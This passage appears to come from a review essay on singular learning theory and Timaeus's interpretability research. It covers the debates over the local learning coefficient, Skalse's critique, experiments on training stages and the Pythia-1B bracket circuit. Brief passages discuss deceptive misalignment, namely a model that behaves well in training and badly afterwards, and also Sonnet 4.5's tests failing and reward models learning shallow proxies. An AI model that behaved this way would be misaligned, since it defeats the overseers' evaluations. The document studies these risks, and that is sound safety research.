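Critics of the pragmatic view think it will favor the wrong research. One commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse science if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, argues that interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods but has to beat them on the same tasks, so only work that improves the score survives, even if it explains little.

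Nanda's team concedes some of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs, but they think some of it should continue. They claim that the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a more practical one.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the team accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task. The prediction can be as simple as forecasting that a given intervention will have a given effect, which researchers then check. Timaeus's plan to choose data that will produce a wanted structure involves such predictions, and researchers can test them without a complete theory. They would still have to show that the theory led them to better data than common sense or trial and error would have.

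### Whether understanding is necessary, or possible

Some people might say that alignment does not need a theory of how data shapes networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer this view under the heading "Empiricism is Enough", but they name nobody who holds it. They cite the empirical alignment methods that developers have used so far and the fact that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no such theory. Nanda's team holds a similar but much weaker view, that safety does not require near-complete reverse-engineering. They do not claim that testing and fine-tuning will be enough.

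Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply by extending their steam-engine argument to nuclear power stations, which they say nobody could run safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. The example is fair, but it doesn't show that AI is similar. A critic could answer with technologies that became safe mainly through testing and regulation. The Sonnet 4.5 case is a better argument for their view, because the tests stopped working and researchers had to look inside the model to find that out. However, the tool that fixed the tests was simple and needed no theory of learning.

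The opposite objection is that networks are too complicated to understand well enough, so effort should go into policy and into safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who cite Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy for this view, reply that sparse autoencoders have found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, and that larger models may be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler, shared representations. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who in 1926 defended studying the interior of stars, which no telescope could reach.

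They wrote this in early 2025, and by the end of that year Nanda's team had cut back its work on autoencoders. The team's overall impression is that networks contain some legible structure that drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress on these rules of thumb. The LLC covers them, because it measures everything in the component that affects the loss, but it does not identify what any of it does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves call it "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

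Hoogland and colleagues had listed several ways their own approach could run into this problem. Most of the important structures might form gradually, leaving few transitions to study. Transitions might instead be so common that researchers could not identify the important ones, or so large that each involved most of the network and researchers had to interpret the whole network again. Or the structures might be so isolated from each other that understanding them would not explain the finished model as a whole.

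They answered the worry about size by citing evidence that learning is local. Networks can perform very well when training is confined to a small number of directions in parameter space, and a network that sorts images into ten categories tends to learn within about ten directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because learning in only a few directions can still change every weight in the network, and a refined LLC is most informative when the structure sits in one component. One sceptic on LessWrong expected the behaviours that matter most to be spread over a large fraction of the parameters. If so, measuring heads one at a time would miss much of what matters.

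### Whether the work speeds up capabilities

If Timaeus succeeds in explaining how training produces abilities, others could use the explanation to build more capable systems sooner. Timaeus acknowledged this risk when it launched in October 2023, and promised institutional arrangements for handling it by the end of its first research sprint. It also saw a risk in drawing more scientists into the field, but thought they would come anyway as the dangers of AI became more visible.

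A commenter on the announcement asked whether the group would consider not publishing by default, since interpretability might help produce dangerous systems long before anyone understood them well enough to control them. A member of the group replied that it did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that its current projects did not pose a significant risk of this kind.

Mikhail Samin had asked a more specific question in a comment on the July outline: could researchers look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok, and if so, wouldn't that advance capabilities? Grokking is when a network that has memorised its training examples later starts to get new ones right. Murfet replied that, in the group's limited experience, the learning coefficient seemed to show a transition before training and test performance did, but he did not know whether it would do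 so early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. His reply did not address the question about capabilities. In the 2024 interview, he said the work might have some of the same drawbacks as other interpretability research.

Hoogland's point that capability and alignment training differ mostly in their data makes the worry more serious. A reliable method for choosing data that produces a desired structure in a model would also help a company train a model to program better, and companies have a strong commercial reason to use it that way. The risk grows as the research succeeds, so the group's judgement that its 2023 projects were safe to pursue is only weak evidence about the safety of a working version of patterning.

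Murfet's account of deep and shallow patterns suggests a reply. If networks learn the deep patterns behind their capabilities without much help, while alignment depends on shallow ones that are easily lost, then knowing how to make a network retain a pattern should help alignment more than capabilities. Even an early sceptic, who could think of no application of the theory that was both plausible and considerably useful, guessed that a better general understanding of training would probably do more for safety than for capabilities. These are guesses, and the reply depends on an account that Murfet himself says lacks support.

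### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how to divide effort between long-term science and immediate problems, and experiments won't settle all of that. But much of it depends on questions of fact:

- Does ordinary training favour the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favours? Kosoy wants a theory that covers practical algorithms, while Timaeus relies on experiments.
- Do the behaviours that matter for safety form in parts of a network small enough to measure separately? Results on induction circuits can't answer this for deception, because copying a repeated sequence is a much simpler behaviour.
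- Do the LLC and related measurements reveal anything that cheaper methods miss? A fair test would give both the same model and the same problem, and would count the computing cost.
- How soon will dangerous systems arrive, and how much will they resemble today's? Nanda's team thinks that if they come soon they will probably look fairly similar to current language models, which favours work on current models. They grant that foundational science looks better if AGI turns out to be very different.
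- Does control over training data help developers more with alignment or with capability? It would be useful to know whether data chosen by these methods improves safe behaviour more than it improves, say, coding, compared with the best data that developers can already choose without them.

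## Whether Bayesian theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, and neither side of this debate doubts them. People disagree about how much they say about a network that somebody has trained in the ordinary way. To use them as Timaeus does, one has to assume three things:

- Gradient descent ends up roughly where the posterior puts its weight.
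- Results proved for unlimited data are good approximations for the amounts of data developers have.
- Regions of parameters with a low LLC compute functions that do well on new inputs.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a perfect sampler with plenty of data could still settle on a region whose function generalises badly.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

On the toy loss (u + v)², gradient descent stops at a point that depends on where it started, even with random batches of examples. The Bayesian posterior spreads along the whole line of minima, u + v = 0, and depends on the prior, not on a starting point. The two can therefore differ, and measuring the difference in real networks requires experiments.

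Joar Skalse, who attended the 2023 summit, thinks this difference is not a serious problem. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he criticizes the theory on other grounds but accepts that gradient descent is empirically close to Bayesian sampling. He was a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained small networks many times on the same data and compared the frequency of each resulting function with an estimate of its posterior probability. The two agreed well across several orders of magnitude.

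That result is encouraging, but it falls short of what Timaeus needs. It compared functions, identified by the labels they gave to test examples, and the posterior estimate treated the networks as infinitely wide. Timaeus's tools describe neighbourhoods in the parameter space of a particular finite network, and two networks can compute the same function in neighbourhoods with very different geometry.

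Some of the theory's defenders see a bigger gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling than Skalse does. One commenter pointed to networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), which sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution is available. The commenter thought this made sense only if the two processes are very different. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so a sampler would sometimes find it too. Skalse then asked whether networks find it more often than the theory predicts, which would be a good test.

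### From unlimited data to real datasets

The free-energy formula keeps the terms that grow with n and drops the rest, but for a large network the dropped terms may not be small. With a million examples, an LLC lower by 1 reduces the free energy by log n, or 13.8. A competing region that is twice as wide in each of 20 directions has its free energy reduced by 20 × log 2, or 13.9, which cancels the advantage, and a language model has billions of directions. A forum comment, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues more generally that the approximation's errors at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

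Skalse objects that generalisation with unlimited data was never mysterious, because classical learning theory already explains it for any well-behaved learner. He also doubts that the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss meet, dominate the posterior. His example is the loss min(|x|, |y|), whose valleys are the two axes. They meet at the origin, but a random walk on this loss spends most of its time elsewhere.

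Watanabe's theorems don't cover Skalse's loss because it has sharp corners. Under x²y², a smooth loss with the same valleys, the posterior concentrates at the origin as the theory predicts, but slowly. Suppose the prior is uniform on the square from −1 to 1. The small square within 0.1 of the origin in each direction is 1% of the area. Under Skalse's loss, it holds about 10% of the posterior however much data there is. Under x²y², it holds about 42% after a million examples and 69% after a trillion, so a developer may never have enough data to get close to the predicted limit.

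A defender replied that whether the approximation works at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and that in small models it had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data. He said it was still unclear whether this holds for language models.

### From a simple region to a function that generalises

Skalse's main criticism would apply even with a perfect sampler and ideal data. He starts by asking why a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new digits, when we should expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to predict new points poorly. A commenter objected that polynomials, too, often improve as one adds terms. The same sort of network can also fit randomly assigned labels, so it could have learned a function that fits the training images but does badly on new ones, and it usually doesn't. Training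 must somehow favour simple functions among those that fit the data.

As Skalse reconstructs it, singular learning theory explains this by saying that the posterior concentrates on regions with a low LLC, that these regions have few effective parameters, and that they therefore compute simple functions. He accepts the theorem about the posterior. But he says that nothing in the theory connects a low LLC to a simple function, and he offers a learner with 15 parameters as a counterexample:

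f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Intuitively, the constant function is the best guess, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest LLC because more changes to the parameters leave that function unchanged.

This turns out to be wrong if one works through the definition. With data only at x = 1, the loss depends on nothing but the sum of the five coefficients, and changing θ₁ always changes that sum. The loss therefore rises in one direction and stays flat along the other fourteen, and the LLC is 1/2 at all five solutions. (With enough varied inputs to determine the whole polynomial, it is 5/2 for each of them, since a product of parameters near zero contributes 1/2 however many factors it has.)

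The learner does favour x⁴, but for a different reason. If we draw each parameter at random between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴ has an average size of 1/2, while the constant term, a product of five parameters, averages 1/32 in size, so functions with a large constant term are rare before the learner sees any data. This is an effect of what Skalse calls the parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. He thinks researchers should study that map directly.

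His example is faulty, but his general point holds because Lau and colleagues' contrived lookup-table model supports it. Murfet granted in the comments that such models exist, but replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a given model and was never meant to measure how complicated a function is in itself.

Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thought the theory came close to answering this, apart from the problems of gradient descent and finite data. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He said the theory gives no deep reason for this, though it reduces the question to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also agreed that some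 introductory posts had led readers to expect too much.

Other replies tried to close the gap:

- Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the learning coefficient already depends on the parameter-function map, along with the prior and the true distribution. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us which maps make simple functions cheap.
- Suppose that a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four learns it. The spare unit leaves free directions, so the LLC is lower than for data that need all four units. Skalse objected that this assumes the world resembles a small network.
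- Skalse's polynomial has the same symmetries everywhere, whereas a network can gain new ones as its function gets simpler. A ReLU network with one input draws a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along without changing the function. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but said that one could design other models where it fails.

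By the end, both sides believed that a low LLC usually goes with simplicity in real networks, though neither claimed the theory proves this. Skalse added that if one assumes this link, his own explanation doesn't need the LLC. But he expected the theory to be useful for studying sudden changes in training, where Murfet also thought its value lay.

### Simple solutions that training later abandons

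If gradient descent does something like internal model selection, a network should move during training from simple solutions that fit less well to complicated ones that fit better. Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators have looked for this pattern in two quite different settings.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers to do regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model predicted the output for a new input. The training rules came from a fixed set. When that set was neither very small nor very large, the transformers at first behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the prompt and also works for rules outside the set. Later they specialised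 in the rules from training.

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the only training rules are "multiply by 3" and "multiply by −1", and a new prompt follows "multiply by 2". With enough examples, ridge regression estimates a multiplier close to 2, while a fully specialised model uses the nearest training rule and multiplies by 3. The specialised model is more accurate on the training rules, however, because it only has to identify which one applies. Carroll and colleagues explain the change from ridge regression to specialisation as a shifting tradeoff between loss and complexity, and report that LLC measurements support this.

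The other setting is reinforcement learning, which standard singular learning theory doesn't cover because the agent generates its own data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by replacing loss with regret, which is how far the average return of a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best possible.

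They give each policy a posterior weight equal to its prior times exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of recorded episodes. To estimate one policy's regret from episodes that another produced, they weight each episode by the candidate policy's probability of taking the same actions, divided by the original policy's probability. An episode counts double if those probabilities are 0.2 for the candidate and 0.1 for the original. They then prove that free energy has the same form as before, with regret in place of loss. A simpler policy with higher regret can therefore have more posterior weight than one with lower regret until n is large enough.

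The theorem requires that no possible episode, even a lucky one, earn more than the best achievable average from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, but the requirement rules out many environments that involve chance. At solutions that are only locally best, the formula needs another condition, which researchers have to check case by case. These solutions matter most for alignment, since a simple, misaligned policy with higher regret would be one of them.

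For the experiment, they trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The network passed through three long phases with quick changes between them, and the LLC rose at each change. These are the averages over 25 runs:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
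|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced both changes most often. Under some other settings, the network skipped the second phase altogether.

A developer who stopped training in the second phase would have an agent that heads for the corner, although it often collects the cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that this may be a different policy from the right one, and that its simplicity keeps the agent from learning the better policy. On what the paper calls the standard view, it is just an unfinished version of the right policy. They suggest that similar things could happen in large models. For example, a reward model might learn that people prefer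 longer answers, because that is simpler than learning what makes an answer good.

Internal model selection may predict the order in which solutions appear, but it can't be used to determine which solution a developer should want. In the regression task, the early, simple solution was the one that handled new problems, and further training destroyed it. But in the gridworld, the early solutions had the wrong goal, and further training corrected it.

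Both experiments fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages. The rise in the LLC is a more specific prediction, but complicated behaviour might also come later simply because gradient descent takes longer to learn it.

Predicting when each change happens would be a harder test. The estimated LLC rises by about 98 between the first two phases. If the regret gap were 0.1, the posterior would switch at about 8,900 episodes, or at about 19,300 if the true LLC gap were twice the estimate. Lau and colleagues advise against trusting absolute LLC values, so such a forecast would mean little at present. Even a reliable forecast would need a rule for converting training steps into the number of episodes, n, and Elliott and colleagues call the exact relation between the posterior and gradient descent an open problem.

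### Programs, singularities and structural Bayesianism

Timaeus also wants to know how a network computes its function, so it relies on structural Bayesianism. The best mathematical support for that idea comes from work on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proposed treating programs as singularities of a loss function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) worked out how this geometry relates to a program's structure.

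A program is normally discrete, with nothing "near" it. To give it a continuous neighborhood, Murfet and Troiani run it on a universal machine, which simulates other machines by looking up their rules, and let each lookup return a wrong entry with some probability. These probabilities are the parameters, and the original program runs when they are all zero. As they rise, the loss goes up whenever a misreading changes the final answer, so the shape of the loss around a program depends on which misreadings change its answer.

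They prove that, for a polynomial with the same learning coefficient as the loss, the derivatives at a correct program can be computed by counting the patterns of misreadings that flip the answer. The second derivative for a pair of possible misreadings depends on how many ways each one alone can flip the answer on a given input. It is proportional to the product of those two counts, averaged over inputs. If a program sorts its inputs into two kinds and handles each kind with separate rules, no input is sensitive to both sets of rules. The product is therefore zero whenever the two misreadings affect different sets, and the branching appears as a block of zeros in the matrix of second derivatives.

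One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It moves right past each B, and when it reaches an A it switches to "accept" and stays there. They ran it for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters. Its table allows 30 kinds of misreading, and 24 of them never change the answer when they happen once, so the loss is flat in those directions. For instance, what the machine writes on the tape as it accepts makes no difference, because it never leaves the accept state. Combinations of misreadings that offset each other add two more flat directions, so the loss curves in only four directions out of 30.

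Two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry, and with enough data the posterior then favours the one with the lower LLC. Murfet and Troiani take this to mean that Bayesian inference can distinguish between algorithms as well as between their outputs. But the geometry doesn't always separate two algorithms. When Murfet and Troiani compared this machine with a second one for the same task, the curvature was identical for the one misreading they examined in both.

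The proofs cover machines with a fixed set of symbols and states that run for a fixed number of steps on finitely many inputs and give yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, Murfet and Troiani offer structural Bayesianism only as a hypothesis. The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine. If that machine has a built-in shortcut that recognises part of a program and looks up the result, the structure of that part disappears from the geometry. Murfet and Troiani also say that most ways of making programs continuous would show no deep relation between geometry and structure, and that their method shows one because they designed it to do so.

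This makes the step to neural networks large. Nobody designed a network's weights so that small changes in them would correspond to meaningful errors in a computation. Small changes might still do so, since each weight takes part in a specific operation, but researchers have to show this by experiment.

### What a guarantee would require

Resolution aims for an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method reaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once the training time, the amount of data and so on are large enough. This is weaker than a proof that a trained network is safe. Resolution aims to prove such guarantees for alignment methods such as debate, under stated assumptions about training, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Asymptotic guarantees have been proved for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks,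 and Resolution is not trying to prove them for neural networks.

According to Elliott and colleagues, existing guarantees assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. Their theorem shows one way training could fail to do so. Even if gradient descent sampled exactly from the posterior, until about 1.4 million examples it would favor a misaligned solution whose LLC was 10 lower and whose loss was 0.0001 higher than the aligned solution's. Turning this into a guarantee would require knowing the loss and LLC of every bad solution that training might favor over the aligned one, including those nobody has thought of.

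A model that behaves perfectly in training and badly afterwards is even harder to rule out, because its training loss is no higher than the aligned model's. If it is also simpler, more data of the same kind only increases the odds in its favour. To rule it out, developers would have to train on situations in which the two models behave differently, so they would need some idea of what those situations are.

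## Whether the learning coefficient tracks what a network has learned

Nobody has proved that the geometry around a trained neural network reflects the algorithms inside it, so Timaeus has looked for the connection by experiment. Its researchers estimate the LLC at many points in training and compare the estimates with other measurements of what the network does. They started with networks small enough that they knew roughly what to expect.

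### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two networks in which Timaeus first reported hidden transitions. One is a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The researchers estimated its LLC at many checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. Each estimate averaged 20 SGLD runs of 200 steps, and the full set took about 200 hours on one graphics processor.

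They smoothed the curve of estimates and used its plateaus, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling, to divide training into five stages. They then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads that matched the stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
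| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to focus on the previous token, and the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
| 5 | After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

The induction circuit therefore took two stages to form, one for each kind of head in it. Its foundations appeared earlier, in the second stage of training, when the heads that later formed the circuit began to write to and read from the same part of each token's list of numbers. At that point neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit. The researchers detected the early connection with a separate measure of how strongly two heads connect, not with the LLC.

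The other network has about 50,000 parameters and does regression from examples in its prompt, with a new random rule for every prompt. During the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. Between then and about step 40,000, it learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. The estimated LLC fell sharply over the same period, while many weights in the network's last normalisation layer, which rescales the numbers before the final output, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these zero weights explain part of the fall.

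A developer who watched only the average loss would have seen the network improve but missed that it was becoming more fragile. The LLC curve let the researchers detect a change without knowing in advance what it was, though they had to use other methods to identify it.

The falls in the LLC are harder for the theory to explain. Internal model selection normally moves from simple solutions to complicated ones, so the LLC should rise. The theory also allows the LLC to fall at constant loss, because that would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the LLC is only defined at a local minimum of the loss and a partly trained network is rarely at one.

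I would worry more about the order of the work, because the researchers found the boundaries first and then looked for changes to match them.

 

With enough measures to choose from, some will change during any period of training. Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training from other random starting points, so noise in a single run is a less likely explanation, but this problem remains. A stronger test would fix the list of measures first, then check whether they change more at the LLC's boundaries than at boundaries drawn at random. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave the search for a causal connection to future work.

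### Stages or S-shaped curves

Critics could reasonably complain that "phase transition" often means only an S-shaped curve. Performance on any skill that a network lacks at the start of training and has at the end will be flat, then rise, then flatten again. If the LLC rises along with the skill, it will also have a plateau before and after the rise, whether or not anything special happened during it.

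The choice of time axis can also make smooth learning look like a transition. Suppose a skill improves as 1 − exp(−t/1,000), where t is the number of training steps. Improvement is fastest at the first step and slows from then on, so there is no transition. On a logarithmic time axis, the same curve stays nearly flat until about step 100, climbs steeply around step 1,000 and levels off by step 5,000. Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus on a logarithmic axis. A true plateau is flat on either axis, but they also counted slopes below a small threshold as plateaus. On a logarithmic axis, the same rate of change per step gives a slope ten times smaller at step 1,000 than at step 10,000.

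They claim less than the phrase suggests, since they expect the changes in larger models to be gradual and say that the general link between developmental stages and jumps of the Bayesian posterior "remains to be understood". As examples of actual jumps, they cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. In these, both the posterior and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC also changed suddenly.

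The complaint about the phrase "phase transition" is fair, but it doesn't explain why the regression network's LLC fell for a long time while its performance on typical prompts improved. The stages are better evidence that the LLC reflects something besides the loss than that phase transitions occurred.

### Telling attention heads apart

A single LLC for a whole network doesn't show which part of the network changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore measured the LLC of each attention head separately in the same kind of two-layer language model. They first sorted the heads by function. Some attend to the previous token, some attend to the current token, and some are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads because removing one tends to make the model worse at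 predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps.

The heads' LLC curves looked alike at the start of training, then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into groups that matched the types. Heads with a low LLC at the end of training tended to follow simple rules such as copying or matching brackets. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorised more multigrams. A measure of complexity should behave this way, since a long list of sequences takes more information to specify than a rule for copying.

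Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, without seeing how the curves developed.

In their most convincing result, the researchers correctly predicted how LLCs would differ between code and the training text. Because programmers often reuse the same names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code and multigram heads to have a lower one. The two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code than the other. When the researchers removed that head, the model's predictions worsened most for punctuation and special characters, which was less true of the other head. This confirmed the difference they had found from geometry, although the confirmation rests on a selection of examples.

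The researchers also found a circuit that nobody had described before. To separate simple patterns from complicated ones, they measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can only produce simple multigrams. Around the third stage, the LLCs on this text began to fall relative to those on ordinary text, and the drop was large in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising because these heads seemed to do the same thing throughout training. The researchers guessed that the heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the second layer's computation of harder ones.

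The researchers checked this using a second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets. When they cut off its input from the first-layer multigram heads, the model got worse at closing nested brackets, and this dependence appeared at about the time they had predicted. By the end of training, the same cut had only a small effect on brackets without nesting.

These experiments show that refined LLCs can help researchers find structure they did not know about, at least in a tiny model that they can check by hand. Wang and colleagues believe that a head with a higher estimated LLC than another also has a higher true LLC, but they do not claim that the estimated values are accurate.

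### Compression in larger models

Researchers can test the LLC in larger models by compressing them, without knowing what any component does. Quantisation, for example, rounds each weight to a coarser grid so that it takes fewer bits to store, and factorisation replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. If a low LLC means that the weights can change in many directions with little effect on the loss, a network with a low LLC should withstand more compression.

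Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They started from the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of its parameters and the data. They extended it to singular models and proved that a code exists whose excess length, for large amounts of data, depends on the LLC. In the experiments, the estimated LLC correlated closely with how far they could compress a model, and the relation was linear for some compression methods.

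The theorem does not quite predict the experiments, because practical compression is cruder than an ideal code. For example, the toy losses u² + v² and (u + v)² have LLCs of 1 and 1/2. An ideal code for the second loss can store u very roughly and then choose v to cancel the error. Rounding can't do this because it treats each weight separately. If the two rounding errors are independent, they raise both losses by the same amount on average, so the effect of rounding would not reflect the difference in LLC.

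The correlation in real models is therefore an empirical finding and not just a consequence of the theorem. It may also have a simple explanation. Rounding disturbs the weights and raises the loss, and the LLC estimate measures how much the loss rises when SGLD disturbs the weights. A network that is robust to one disturbance will probably be robust to the other, even if the estimate is a poor measure of the true LLC.

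### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

By 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related tools to models with billions of parameters, including a 9-billion-parameter reward model. According to Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, nobody had applied them to a pretrained language model whose mechanism was already known from other evidence. They first identified a circuit in Pythia-1B by intervening on its components, then compared it with the geometry of the loss landscape.

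They chose the task of closing nested brackets. After "( [", the only closing bracket that can come next is "]". A conventional program solves this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open, with the most recent on top. Pythia-1B is mediocre at the task. Its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

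The model has 144 components, of which 128 are attention heads and 16 are MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token's list of numbers separately. Ji and colleagues assigned 26 of them to a circuit with five steps:

1. Encode the current bracket.
2. Update the stack.
3. Read off which type of bracket has to close next.
4. Convert that type into a closing bracket.
5. Shape the final prediction.

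To check the second step, they took the outputs of the components responsible for it and erased 24 directions that seemed to encode the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they erased 24 random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is a good but incomplete account of the task, since keeping only the directions they had identified preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one.

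They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints, with two changes to the usual method. First, they replaced the error on the data with a measure of how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's own. This measure is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, even mid-training. Second, they fixed in advance how far the weights could move. A random change to a component counted only if the model's predictions stayed almost the same.

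### Curvature, counting and causal effect

The Fisher trace and the LLC are two natural ways to summarise how tightly the data constrain a component. The Fisher trace sums the curvature of the loss over all directions. When the loss is quadratic, the LLC is half the number of directions with any curvature. A component with a single direction of curvature 100 and a component with 100 directions of curvature 1 both have a trace of 100, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 50.

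An LLC estimate can behave like the trace of the Hessian or like a count of steep directions, depending on the sampler's settings. If the data have little influence compared with the pull towards the trained weights, each direction contributes in proportion to its curvature, so the estimate follows the trace. If the data have a lot of influence, each steep direction contributes about one half, so the estimate is about half the number of steep directions.

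Ji and colleagues compared both quantities with each component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions change when its output is set to zero. They looked at changes from one checkpoint to the next and used rank correlations, after removing what the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. As a control, they compared each component's geometry with the typical causal effect across the model (the median at each checkpoint) in place of its own. These are the medians over all 144 components:

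| Measure of the component | Correlation with its own causal effect | Correlation with the typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with a component's own effect, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. On a smaller panel of components, it was the same with fresh inputs as with the original ones. The trace followed the typical component's effect almost as well, so it mostly reflects a trend that the whole model shares. Some of the relation is specific to the component, since the correlation dropped to 0.26 when the trace was compared with the effect of another component picked at random. As a monitoring tool, the trace would be better at showing when the model is changing than at showing which components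 are changing.

The sensitivity in the last row measures how fast the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly. It tracks the causal effect almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because setting the output to zero is an extreme case of shrinking it. Researchers can compute the sensitivity without a sampler or singular learning theory. Once Ji and colleagues took it into account, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to the causal effect.

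The count is the closest of the three to the LLC and is fairly specific to each component, but it did worst on the components whose role the researchers knew. The correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The researchers' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that were already constrained, and a count doesn't measure the size of that effect.

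For example, suppose a component contributes s·θ to the output, with θ trained to 1, and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Removing the component raises the loss by s²/2, but the LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s. If s grows from 1 to 3 during training, the component becomes nine times as important while its LLC stays the same, because the LLC doesn't depend on how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. This is a disadvantage when the LLC is used to track what a network has learned.

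The count also grew about fourfold each time the researchers gave the data ten times as much weight, because the curvatures in a real network range from large to tiny without a gap. The cutoff between constrained and free directions is therefore a choice, and the absolute LLC of an attention head means little unless the settings are reported with it.

They also asked whether the LLC estimates contained anything beyond curvature, since singular learning theory was built to handle directions that are flatter than quadratic. Within the region where predictions stay the same, they found almost nothing, with the leading correction to the curvature making up about 0.03% of the estimate. At the settings tested, the Fisher information gave practically the same answer as the LLC estimates. The LLC is defined in a limit that no finite measurement reaches, so the flatter directions could still matter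 with far more data.

At the end of training, an LLC estimate ranked the components much as their causal effects did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where nobody had identified the circuit and there were only 177 positions to score, the correlation was 0.16. The estimates also depended on the choice of units, although in theory the LLC does not. When the researchers let every weight move by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to typical weight size, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

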